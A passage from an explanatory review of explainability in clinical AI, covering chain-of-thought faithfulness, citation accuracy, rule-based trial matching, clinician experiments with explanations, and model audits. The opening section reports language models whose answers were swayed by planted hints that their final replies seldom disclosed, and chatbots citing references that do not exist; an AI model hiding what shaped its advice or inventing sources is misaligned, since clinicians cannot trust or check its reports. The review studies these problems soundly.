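For clinicians, the gap between the chain of thought and the final reply may matter more. In a cruder keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If a product displays only the final reply, the doctor may never see what influenced the advice, even when the chain of thought mentions it. A hospital that wants to investigate errors therefore has reason to ask the vendor to keep the full text, including the chain of thought.

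Two of Young's hints resemble ordinary clinical pressures, such as a doctor typing "I don't think this is sepsis". Models mentioned a professor's supposed opinion in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer, and a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. If an assistant agrees with the doctor's remark but cites only blood results, she may think she has an independent second opinion.

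Clinicians already have newer general-purpose models than the ones tested, and these newer models may do better or worse. The tests also cover only the models' inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal workings.

### Sources a clinician can check

One remedy is to give the clinician evidence for the advice that doesn't depend on how the model works. If the assistant cites a guideline for its advice on lactate, the clinician can read the guideline. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the case.

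General chatbots have often given references that are inaccurate or can't be found. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that of 45 references the chatbot produced, 11 were fully accurate and 15 could not be found. Real references can also be irrelevant. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was told to cite a PubMed identifier for every claim, only 15.3% of the 577 papers it cited were clinically relevant. A doctor who looked up an irrelevant citation would find a real paper and might not notice that it was about another disease.

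Assistants that search the literature before they write largely avoid invented sources. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers traced all 47 of OpenEvidence's citations. They checked only whether the sources existed, so the sources may not support the claims.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant they built to search dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that 60.6% of the sources it cited across 192 questions supported its answers. They found at least one supporting source for 80.2% of the questions, and CORA answered 92.9% of those correctly, compared with 65.8% of the rest. Checking the sources is therefore worthwhile, but a source can also seem to support a wrong answer. In 15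 of 23 such cases, a physician who had started with the right answer gave it up.

Developers can train models to cite sources more accurately. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) rewarded a model for citations that supported its claims. Two physicians found 5.2% of its cited claims unsupported, compared with 29.9% for a model trained only to get the final answer right. The sample deliberately included extra suspicious claims, so neither figure is a typical error rate.

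Even when the error rate per claim is low, a longer reply is more likely to contain an error. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) distinguishes the share of statements that are supported from the share of replies in which every statement is supported. If sources supported 90% of statements and errors were independent, only about 35% of ten-statement replies would be fully supported.

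Doctors' general impressions of sources are a poor substitute for these checks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare OpenEvidence with three general models. OpenEvidence, which sent out the surveys, had its biggest lead on source quality, but in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without citations. Two physicians rating the same pair of answers for verifiability agreed little more than chance would predict.

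The clinician still has to judge whether a source suits the case. A quality grade can show that a trial was well run, but the trial may have excluded patients like hers. Once she has made that judgement, she can defend her decision at the review meeting by pointing to the guideline, and nobody there needs to know how the model works. Citations are much less helpful to an investigator who wants to know why the assistant gave bad advice, because the assistant may have found a respectable source for an answer that came from the clinician's own remark.

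### Decisions derived from explicit rules

Another remedy is to let a language model read the text but leave the decision to explicit rules. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for clinical trial matching, the task of deciding whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria. Its system, VERDICT, has five steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's criteria into logical conditions, each with a link to the original wording.
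2. It looks in the patient's record for a value for each condition. If there is none, a written policy may supply a default. Otherwise the condition stays unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
4. A second solver finds what the decision assumes about unresolved conditions, and the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it.
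5. A language model puts the results into ordinary prose.

Suppose a trial requires normal kidney function and the patient's record contains no kidney test. An ordinary assistant might assume that kidney function is normal without stating it. VERDICT would list the assumption, and a doctor who knew otherwise could correct it and run the decision again.

The researchers also tested whether the reasons ordinary language-model matchers give for rejecting patients are the real ones. They edited each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the matcher again. The decision changed in 65.0% of cases for the best matcher and 26.6% for the worst. The edits removed all the stated reasons at once, so the unchanged decisions can't be explained by another stated reason that still applied. Some decisions may have stayed the same because the edits were bad, since a clinician who checked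 a sample judged only about 80% of them valid.

In VERDICT, changing the listed facts always reverses the solver's decision, because the solver calculates which changes would reverse it. The solver also applies the same policy to the same facts every time. Ordinary matchers reached the decision the policy required in at most 81% of cases, even with the policy already applied to each condition.

This didn't reduce accuracy. With GPT-4.1, VERDICT matched the reference decision for 90.2% of 552 patient–trial pairs, compared with 87.9% for the best ordinary matcher. Only one clinician compared its rationales with those of two ordinary matchers, preferring VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons and the other matcher's in three, with five ties.

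The guarantee covers only the solver's work. If the language model misreads the record in the second step, the solver will apply correct logic to a false fact. The prose in the last step could also misstate the result. On a second benchmark, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgement in 59 of 363 cases. Ten of these disagreements came from misread text and 31 from the way VERDICT filled gaps in the record. Both benchmarks used made-up patient records, which are tidier than real ones.

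The approach also needs existing written rules. Clinical trials have published entry criteria, but no list of criteria settles whether a patient who looks well two days after surgery has early sepsis.

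## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Researchers test whether explanations are useful by asking clinicians to judge cases with and without them. Most of these experiments report the share of correct decisions, but that share can rise even as clinicians get worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a hospital tests an AI system on 200 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has sepsis, and the system gets 40 wrong. One group of doctors sees only the system's suggestions, while a similar group also sees explanations.

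| | Suggestions only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions followed (of 160) | 144 | 152 |
| Wrong suggestions overridden (of 40) | 16 | 10 |
| Right decisions (of 200) | 160 (80%) | 162 (81%) |

Doctors who saw explanations were more accurate overall, but they also accepted 30 of the system's 40 errors, compared with 24 for doctors who did not see them. The explanations mostly made doctors agree with the system more often, in 182 cases instead of 168. If the explanations had helped them tell good advice from bad, they would have followed more of the correct suggestions and also overridden more of the wrong ones.

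The average went up only because the system is usually right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which it is right, *a* the share of correct suggestions that doctors follow, and *b* the share of wrong ones that they override. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

In this test the system is right in 80% of cases. Explanations raise doctors' accuracy from 90% to 95% when the system is right, but lower it from 40% to 25% when the system is wrong. Suppose another hospital buys the same system, but it is right in only 70% of cases there. If the doctors behave the same way, they are right 75% of the time without explanations and 74% with them. With these accuracy rates, explanations help on average only if the system is right in more than 75% of cases.

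An average also weights every mistake equally. The explanations led to eight more right decisions but also six more wrong ones. If the eight spared patients unnecessary antibiotics and the six were missed cases of sepsis, few people would call that an improvement.

### Separating the AI's effect from the explanation's

An experiment can compare AI with no AI, explained advice with unexplained advice, or correct advice with wrong advice. Writers often treat the result of one comparison as if it settled another. A 2023 experiment in *JAMA* by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues is helpful because it made all three comparisons.

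Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. Half then saw only an AI model's ratings, and the other half also saw a heat map over the chest X-ray. Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

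| | Standard model | Biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Rating and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

AI with a heat map raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but most of that gain came from the rating, and the heat map added only 1.5 points. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11 points, of which the heat map recovered about two. That recovery could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2.

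The heat maps for the biased models revealed the problem by highlighting irrelevant features of the X-ray, such as low bone density in patients over 80. In principle, a clinician who saw this should have discounted the model's rating, but Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand what such a map shows. A doctor looking for pneumonia might easily mistake a bright patch over bone for an imprecise map of the lungs.

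### Advice about treatment

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had already rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). Each clinician handled five cases alone and 12 with a recommendation, which was good in eight cases and bad in four. The researchers created the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

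Each recommendation came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- nothing at all
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four features of the patient's history that supposedly contributed to it
- relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
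|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 on their own and 0.356 with recommendations, although accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667. The average with recommendations combined a small gain from correct advice, which could be chance, with a clear loss from wrong advice.

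Jacobs and colleagues draw attention to the feature list because it was the only format that took the score significantly below the unaided one when the advice was wrong. That result compares explained wrong advice with no AI at all, so it doesn't show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. Clinicians scored 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262 with wrong advice and the feature list, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment is decent evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but weak evidence that they did extra damage.

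How to interpret the scores also depends on how much one trusts the five specialists' judgment. Experienced prescribers working without AI often disagreed with the panel, as their score of 0.357 shows.

Specialists don't agree on the right treatment for sepsis, so in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much extra information influenced doctors' prescriptions instead of how accurate the prescriptions were. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a blood-pressure drug for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommended dose, or that dose with a list of the features that mattered most.

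Showing doctors the AI's dose alone shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour relative to doctors who had no extra information, and showing the dose with an explanation shifted them by 85 ml an hour. Results for the blood-pressure drug were also nearly identical with and without the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues think the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it. Some doctors also said the features listed in the explanation made little physiological sense.

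A recommendation without an explanation can still influence clinicians. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation in which physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. The researchers found no significant link between how unusual a doctor's initial dose was and whether the doctor accepted unsafe recommendations.

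### Results in favour of explanations

The best evidence that explanations help comes from image-based diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose possible melanomas using an AI's predictions, both with and without explanations. According to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the dermatologists were significantly more accurate with the explanations (P = 0.013). This comparison tests the effect of the explanations because the AI's predictions were available both times. Experienced dermatologists gained about as much as inexperienced ones.

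An earlier experiment by the same team, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found higher trust and confidence but no significant gain in accuracy. The system gave its reasons in words and marked the regions they referred to, so a dermatologist could check a stated reason, such as an irregular border, by looking at the mole. Its explanations closely matched those of clinicians.

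*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees judged whether head scans showed bleeding inside the skull. Everyone read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, and one with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Annotated advice made readers less likely to dismiss the AI when it was right. It also improved their performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that did show a bleed.

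*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that correct annotated advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. This figure compares correct annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself and doesn't show how much the annotations added. It also leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong.

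Gaube and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was right in 80% of cases, so readers had about 40 chances to dismiss good advice and ten to accept bad advice. With a less accurate AI, accepting wrong advice would account for more of the harm. Most warnings about medical AI concern automation bias, but a doctor who dismisses a correct alert about a brain bleed can do just as much harm. In the invented test of 200 cases, the explanations halved the number of correct suggestions that doctors rejected, from 16 to eight, and a fair assessment has to include that benefit.

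Some favourable studies can't detect the harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree with the AI more often will appear to improve their accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a more convincing result, from an experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones.

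### Family doctors and skin disease

A larger recent experiment found no such gain. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. Each physician saw 12 cases, and the AI was wrong in two or three of them on average. Some physicians saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level. The others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V.

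The task was hard, and the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI support. AI support added 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone helped most, adding 25.8 points, and the written explanations helped least, adding 17.7. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without any explanation. This is true of the averages, but chance could easily have produced the 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanations (p = 0.268). The experiment gives no reason to think that explanations helped these physicians, and it doesn't establish that they hurt.

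Xu and colleagues also found that wrong AI predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and concluded that physicians resisted the AI's errors. This conclusion is uncertain, because accuracy can't fall much when physicians are right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI, but her accuracy stays the same.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is somewhat better evidence. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and this was more common among the students. But the label also covers someone who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and then gave a different wrong one.

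The same team ran a simpler test with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right in 10 of every 12 cases. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with no AI.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

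These participants weren't clinicians, but their results closely resemble those in the invented test of 200 cases. The written explanations did better overall than predictions alone because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same, they would do worse when the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

An average can also hide differences between individual clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The participants judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage they worked alone, in the second they saw a model's estimate, and in the third they also saw which parts of its training images the model had matched to the one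 being judged.

The ten clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when explanations were added, but this second drop could be due to chance. Six clinicians improved when they saw explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one by 4.6 days. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance without deciding how close an estimate must be to count as correct. They checked whether the model's estimate of the fetus's age was closer to the truth than the sonographer's own first estimate. If it was, the sonographer should have moved towards the model's estimate, and if not, she should have ignored it.

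| Model's estimate | Sonographer's final estimate | Type of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 29 weeks | 28 weeks | Appropriate |
| 29 weeks | 27 weeks | Under-reliance |
| 24 weeks | 26 weeks | Over-reliance |

Participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant. Individual results changed much more than the average did. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. Another dropped from 97% to 69% and wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

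The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. But they had reason to be unsure, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of estimating age by eye.

Explanations always came last in this study, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* has the same problem. In its experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with predictions, and then with predictions and saliency maps together. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% with the maps. The additional gain from the maps was not significant, even though practice could have inflated it.

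### What the reviews found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen tested whether explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline.

This count is only a rough guide because it gives small and large studies the same weight and combines very different explanations and tasks. Studies that found no effect may also have had too few participants to detect one. Still, the count shows that adding an explanation does not reliably make clinicians more accurate.

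The studies that analysed correct and wrong advice separately are more informative. Explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice in two of these studies and wrong advice in three. One study found both effects, as we would expect if explanations sometimes increase agreement without improving judgement.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used advice that the researchers had made up. Most participants therefore knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. They might have taken more care with real patients, or less care if they were busy.

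### Why the results differ

#### Reasons as a sign of competence

People may treat the presence of an explanation as evidence that the system is competent, without examining the explanation itself. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, and the quality of the explanation made no difference. In Xu and colleagues' test with the public, written explanations led to more trust than maps or similar images when the AI was right, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that accepting a fluent story takes less effort than interpreting a heat map.

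With the placebo explanation in the antidepressant study, clinicians' scores fell slightly when the advice was correct and rose slightly when it was wrong. If the mere presence of an explanation made clinicians follow advice more, the scores would have moved the other way in both cases. Perhaps the placebo, a sentence about diagnosis codes, didn't look enough like reasoning to persuade an experienced prescriber.

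#### Explanations that do not reveal the error

Feature attributions don't show whether a prediction is correct. Written explanations can be more misleading because they may give reasons for a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V to explain another model's predictions. When that model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's asymmetry and irregular colour as signs of cancer. GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, which an untrained reader could not easily dispute.

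This may help explain why annotations did well on brain scans. If an annotation marks a supposed bleed, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether there is blood, without knowing how the AI reached its answer. With a heat map over a bone, she has nothing comparable to check, unless she realises that the highlighted location is itself a warning.

Explanations sometimes expose errors. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing its explanation for incorrect advice.

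#### Expertise

Clinicians with less expertise in a task have more to gain from good advice. Nagendran and colleagues summarise an earlier chest X-ray experiment by Gaube's team, in which explanations improved accuracy among physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays but not among specialists.

The same clinicians are often also the least able to recognise bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues also mention a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Expertise in the task probably matters more than seniority, since a senior surgeon may know little about skin disease.

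Jackson and colleagues report an exception to this pattern, a study in which explanations helped experts, but not other clinicians, when the AI was uncertain. Experts may be able to use an explanation to settle a close question, while clinicians with less knowledge can't tell whether the reasons are good.

#### Time and order

Checking an explanation takes time, which a doctor responding to a sepsis alert at night may not have. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found very reassuring, although only three of the 11 studies in that group reported over-reliance or similar biases. In the brain-scan trial, correct annotated advice didn't significantly shorten reading times, and Yesil suggests that readers used the time they might have saved to check the annotations.

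It may also matter whether clinicians see the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. In Xu and colleagues' study, some physicians made a diagnosis first and others saw the AI's suggestion first. Among those given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion first. Zewe reports that the researchers suggest asking users for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's. However, final accuracy was similar in both orders, so the case for this design rests on the risk that clinicians will defer to the AI when it is wrong.

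### Perceived and measured benefit

Clinicians cannot reliably judge whether an explanation has helped them. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely than other doctors to follow the explained recommendations when prescribing. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which experts who found explanations useful performed worse with them.

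The sonographers seem to be an exception, because those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors shrank. The correlation was strong (r = −0.74) but based on only ten people. This finding also doesn't directly contradict the intensive-care result, because Nicolson and colleagues measured accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues measured how closely doctors followed the AI. A doctor can find an explanation useful because it gives her a reason to reject the advice.

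Trust is also a poor substitute for performance. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarises a systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Even when trust rises, clinicians may not change their behaviour. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI.

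The antidepressant study found an even wider gap between opinion and behaviour. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful but followed them less often. Those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all. They were also more confident in their choices but less accurate.

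A doctor's confidence can be useful if it rises and falls with her accuracy, because she can ask a colleague when she is unsure. Xu and colleagues found that the physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy when they worked alone (r = 0.08), but matched it considerably better when they had written explanations (r = 0.49). The match held up even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other formats made it worse. Written explanations added least to the physicians' accuracy, but they may have been the best format for helping them recognise when they were likely to be wrong.

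## Can explanations help investigate errors and audit a system?

Developers, hospital safety officers and investigators can spend weeks on a model, examine thousands of patients together and often rerun the model with altered inputs, whereas a doctor answering an alert has one patient and a few minutes. They can also use different explanations from doctors. Dhar and colleagues match global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour across many cases, to developers and auditors, and explanations of single cases to doctors and patients. Dhar and colleagues also judge attribution methods such as SHAP best suited to developers and auditors, although clinicians tend to rate SHAP charts highest.

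An auditor can look for faults by examining how the model uses its inputs or by comparing its outputs with patient outcomes. Some faults show up in only one of these checks.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts why the project rejected the neural networks anyway. Another method had produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying of pneumonia.

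Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

The researchers could have removed the asthma pattern from the neural networks, for example by retraining them without patients with asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they could not see. The networks might also have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had received aggressive treatment too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one weight.

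Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more accurate model that people could still read. It adds up a separate score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death, and each *f* is a curve or grid that a doctor can inspect. For instance, an asthma score of −0.3 would lower a predicted risk of 10.9% to 8.3%. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than any of the alternatives tested. It had learned the asthma pattern, and it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the earlier project.

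The curves also exposed problems in the records. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Predicted risk was lower when a patient had no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because staff seldom ordered it for people who seemed healthy. A sepsis model that also predicted lower risk when a result was missing could underestimate the risk of a seriously ill patient who looks well.

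Comparing predictions with outcomes would not have exposed the asthma problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care and survived. Caruana (2022) points out that learning such patterns raises a model's accuracy score. The same model would suit a health insurer, but would need repair before anyone used it to choose treatment.

The case is limited evidence for explainability toolkits because the researchers found the pattern in readable models both times and only inferred that the neural networks had learned it. Larger models are also harder to read. Caruana and colleagues' second model, for hospital readmissions, had 3,956 inputs. They could not go through every curve, so they illustrated the model with three patients.

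### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Post hoc explanations helped expose a fault in models that claimed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models from published designs. As is usual, they took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The 112,120 without the disease came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from scientific articles and websites. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

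Researchers first tested the models on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, where the models lost half of their predictive performance. The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. The researchers then used saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the image or the letters marking the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

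The researchers tested this suspicion by swapping the letters between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The new letters multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the X-ray without it by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 X-rays, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

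Testing at another hospital doesn't catch every shortcut. The Spanish data had the same difference in patients' position, which may have helped the models there too. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could do well at both partly by recognising men.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their experiments support the narrower claim that saliency maps can help an auditor decide what to test next. The swaps confirmed the fault, which the auditors had suspected because the maps highlighted letters that were obviously irrelevant. A map that highlighted the lungs would not have raised suspicion, even if the model were relying on image contrast there.

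### Faults that only outcomes revealed

Agyei discusses two well-known failures that researchers found without explaining the model. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with a widely used American electronic health record system. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked its scores against records of which patients at a Michigan hospital developed sepsis. The model missed most of these patients, raised many false alarms, and did much worse than its developer had reported. A list of factors under each alert would not have shown this, and the patients it missed would have had no alert to explain.

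American health systems used a risk score to choose patients for extra support. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted future health-care costs as a proxy for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Race was not an input, so a feature attribution could not have measured its contribution. A perfectly faithful attribution would have shown which inputs predicted cost, but the fault lay in the decision to predict cost.

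| Case | What exposed the fault | What the other approach would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | Reading the model's rules and curves | Accurate predictions, because asthma patients did survive |
| COVID-19 X-rays | A test at other hospitals, then maps and swaps | Either approach alone would have left doubt about the failure or its cause |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Comparing scores with later diagnoses | Reasons for individual alerts, but not the missed patients |
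| Cost-based score | Comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores | Inputs that sensibly predicted cost |

Outcome checks don't require access to a model's workings, so a hospital can run them even when the vendor keeps the design secret. The hospital does need to store the model's scores and have a trustworthy record of who was ill.

More recent audits suggest that few products undergo thorough checks of this kind. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises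 a study of 950 authorised devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

### Reconstructing the sepsis case

An inquiry into one patient's care has a different task from an audit. Suppose the doctor in the sepsis case waited because a repeat lactate test came back normal. The inquiry needs to know what the system produced, what the doctor saw and why she waited. For that, the hospital must have stored the following at the time:

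| Record | In this case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | The version running that night, with a threshold of 0.40 | Whether a later update has changed the model's behaviour |
| Inputs as they stood | High lactate, low blood pressure | What information the model had |
| Output | A risk of 0.60 and an alert at 2 a.m. | Whether the system gave a warning, and when |
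| Explanation shown | Lactate 0.30, blood pressure 0.20 | What the doctor could have checked |
| Doctor's action and reason | She repeated the lactate test and waited because it was normal | Whether her grounds were reasonable |

A clinician's own note matters because the software can't show why she made a decision, and she may remember her reason differently once she knows how the patient fared.

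The hospital should also store scores that were too low to trigger an alert. If the doctor had received no alert, investigators would need to know whether the model gave a low score, lacked an input and gave no score, or produced an alert that never reached her. These failures have different causes, and different people would be accountable for them.

#### Why a recomputed explanation may differ

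If the hospital did not save the explanation, an investigator might try to generate it again. The result could differ from what the doctor saw, for several reasons:

- Staff may have corrected the record. If the laboratory later finds that the first blood sample was spoiled and changes the lactate to a normal value, the model may now give a risk below 0.40. It would then look as if the doctor had never received an alert.
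- The comparison group may be different. An investigator who compared this patient with intensive-care patients instead of ward patients would see blood pressure ranked first, and might blame the doctor for checking the wrong factor.
- The method may involve random sampling, as SHAP and LIME do. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, recommends reporting how stable such explanations are.
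- The vendor may have updated the model or the explanation software.

Language-model assistants add a further problem because their answers can vary between runs. Gigiu notes that changing an assistant's standing instructions can alter its rationales without visibly changing its accuracy. He recommends storing each explanation with a hash of the model and data, a short code that changes if anyone alters either one.

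The saved explanation is good evidence of what the doctor saw, but it may not accurately reflect how the model produced the score. To find out what drove the score, investigators need to rerun the stored version of the model with altered inputs, which is only possible if the vendor keeps old versions in working order.

Even a complete reconstruction of one case may not show whether the model is faulty. A model that catches 80% of sepsis cases will miss one in five even when it performs as its developer described. Investigators learn more by examining the missed cases together. If most of those patients had no lactate result, for example, the model may be treating a missing result as normal. Investigators can check by adding a high result and rerunning the model.

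### A proposal for NHS safety files

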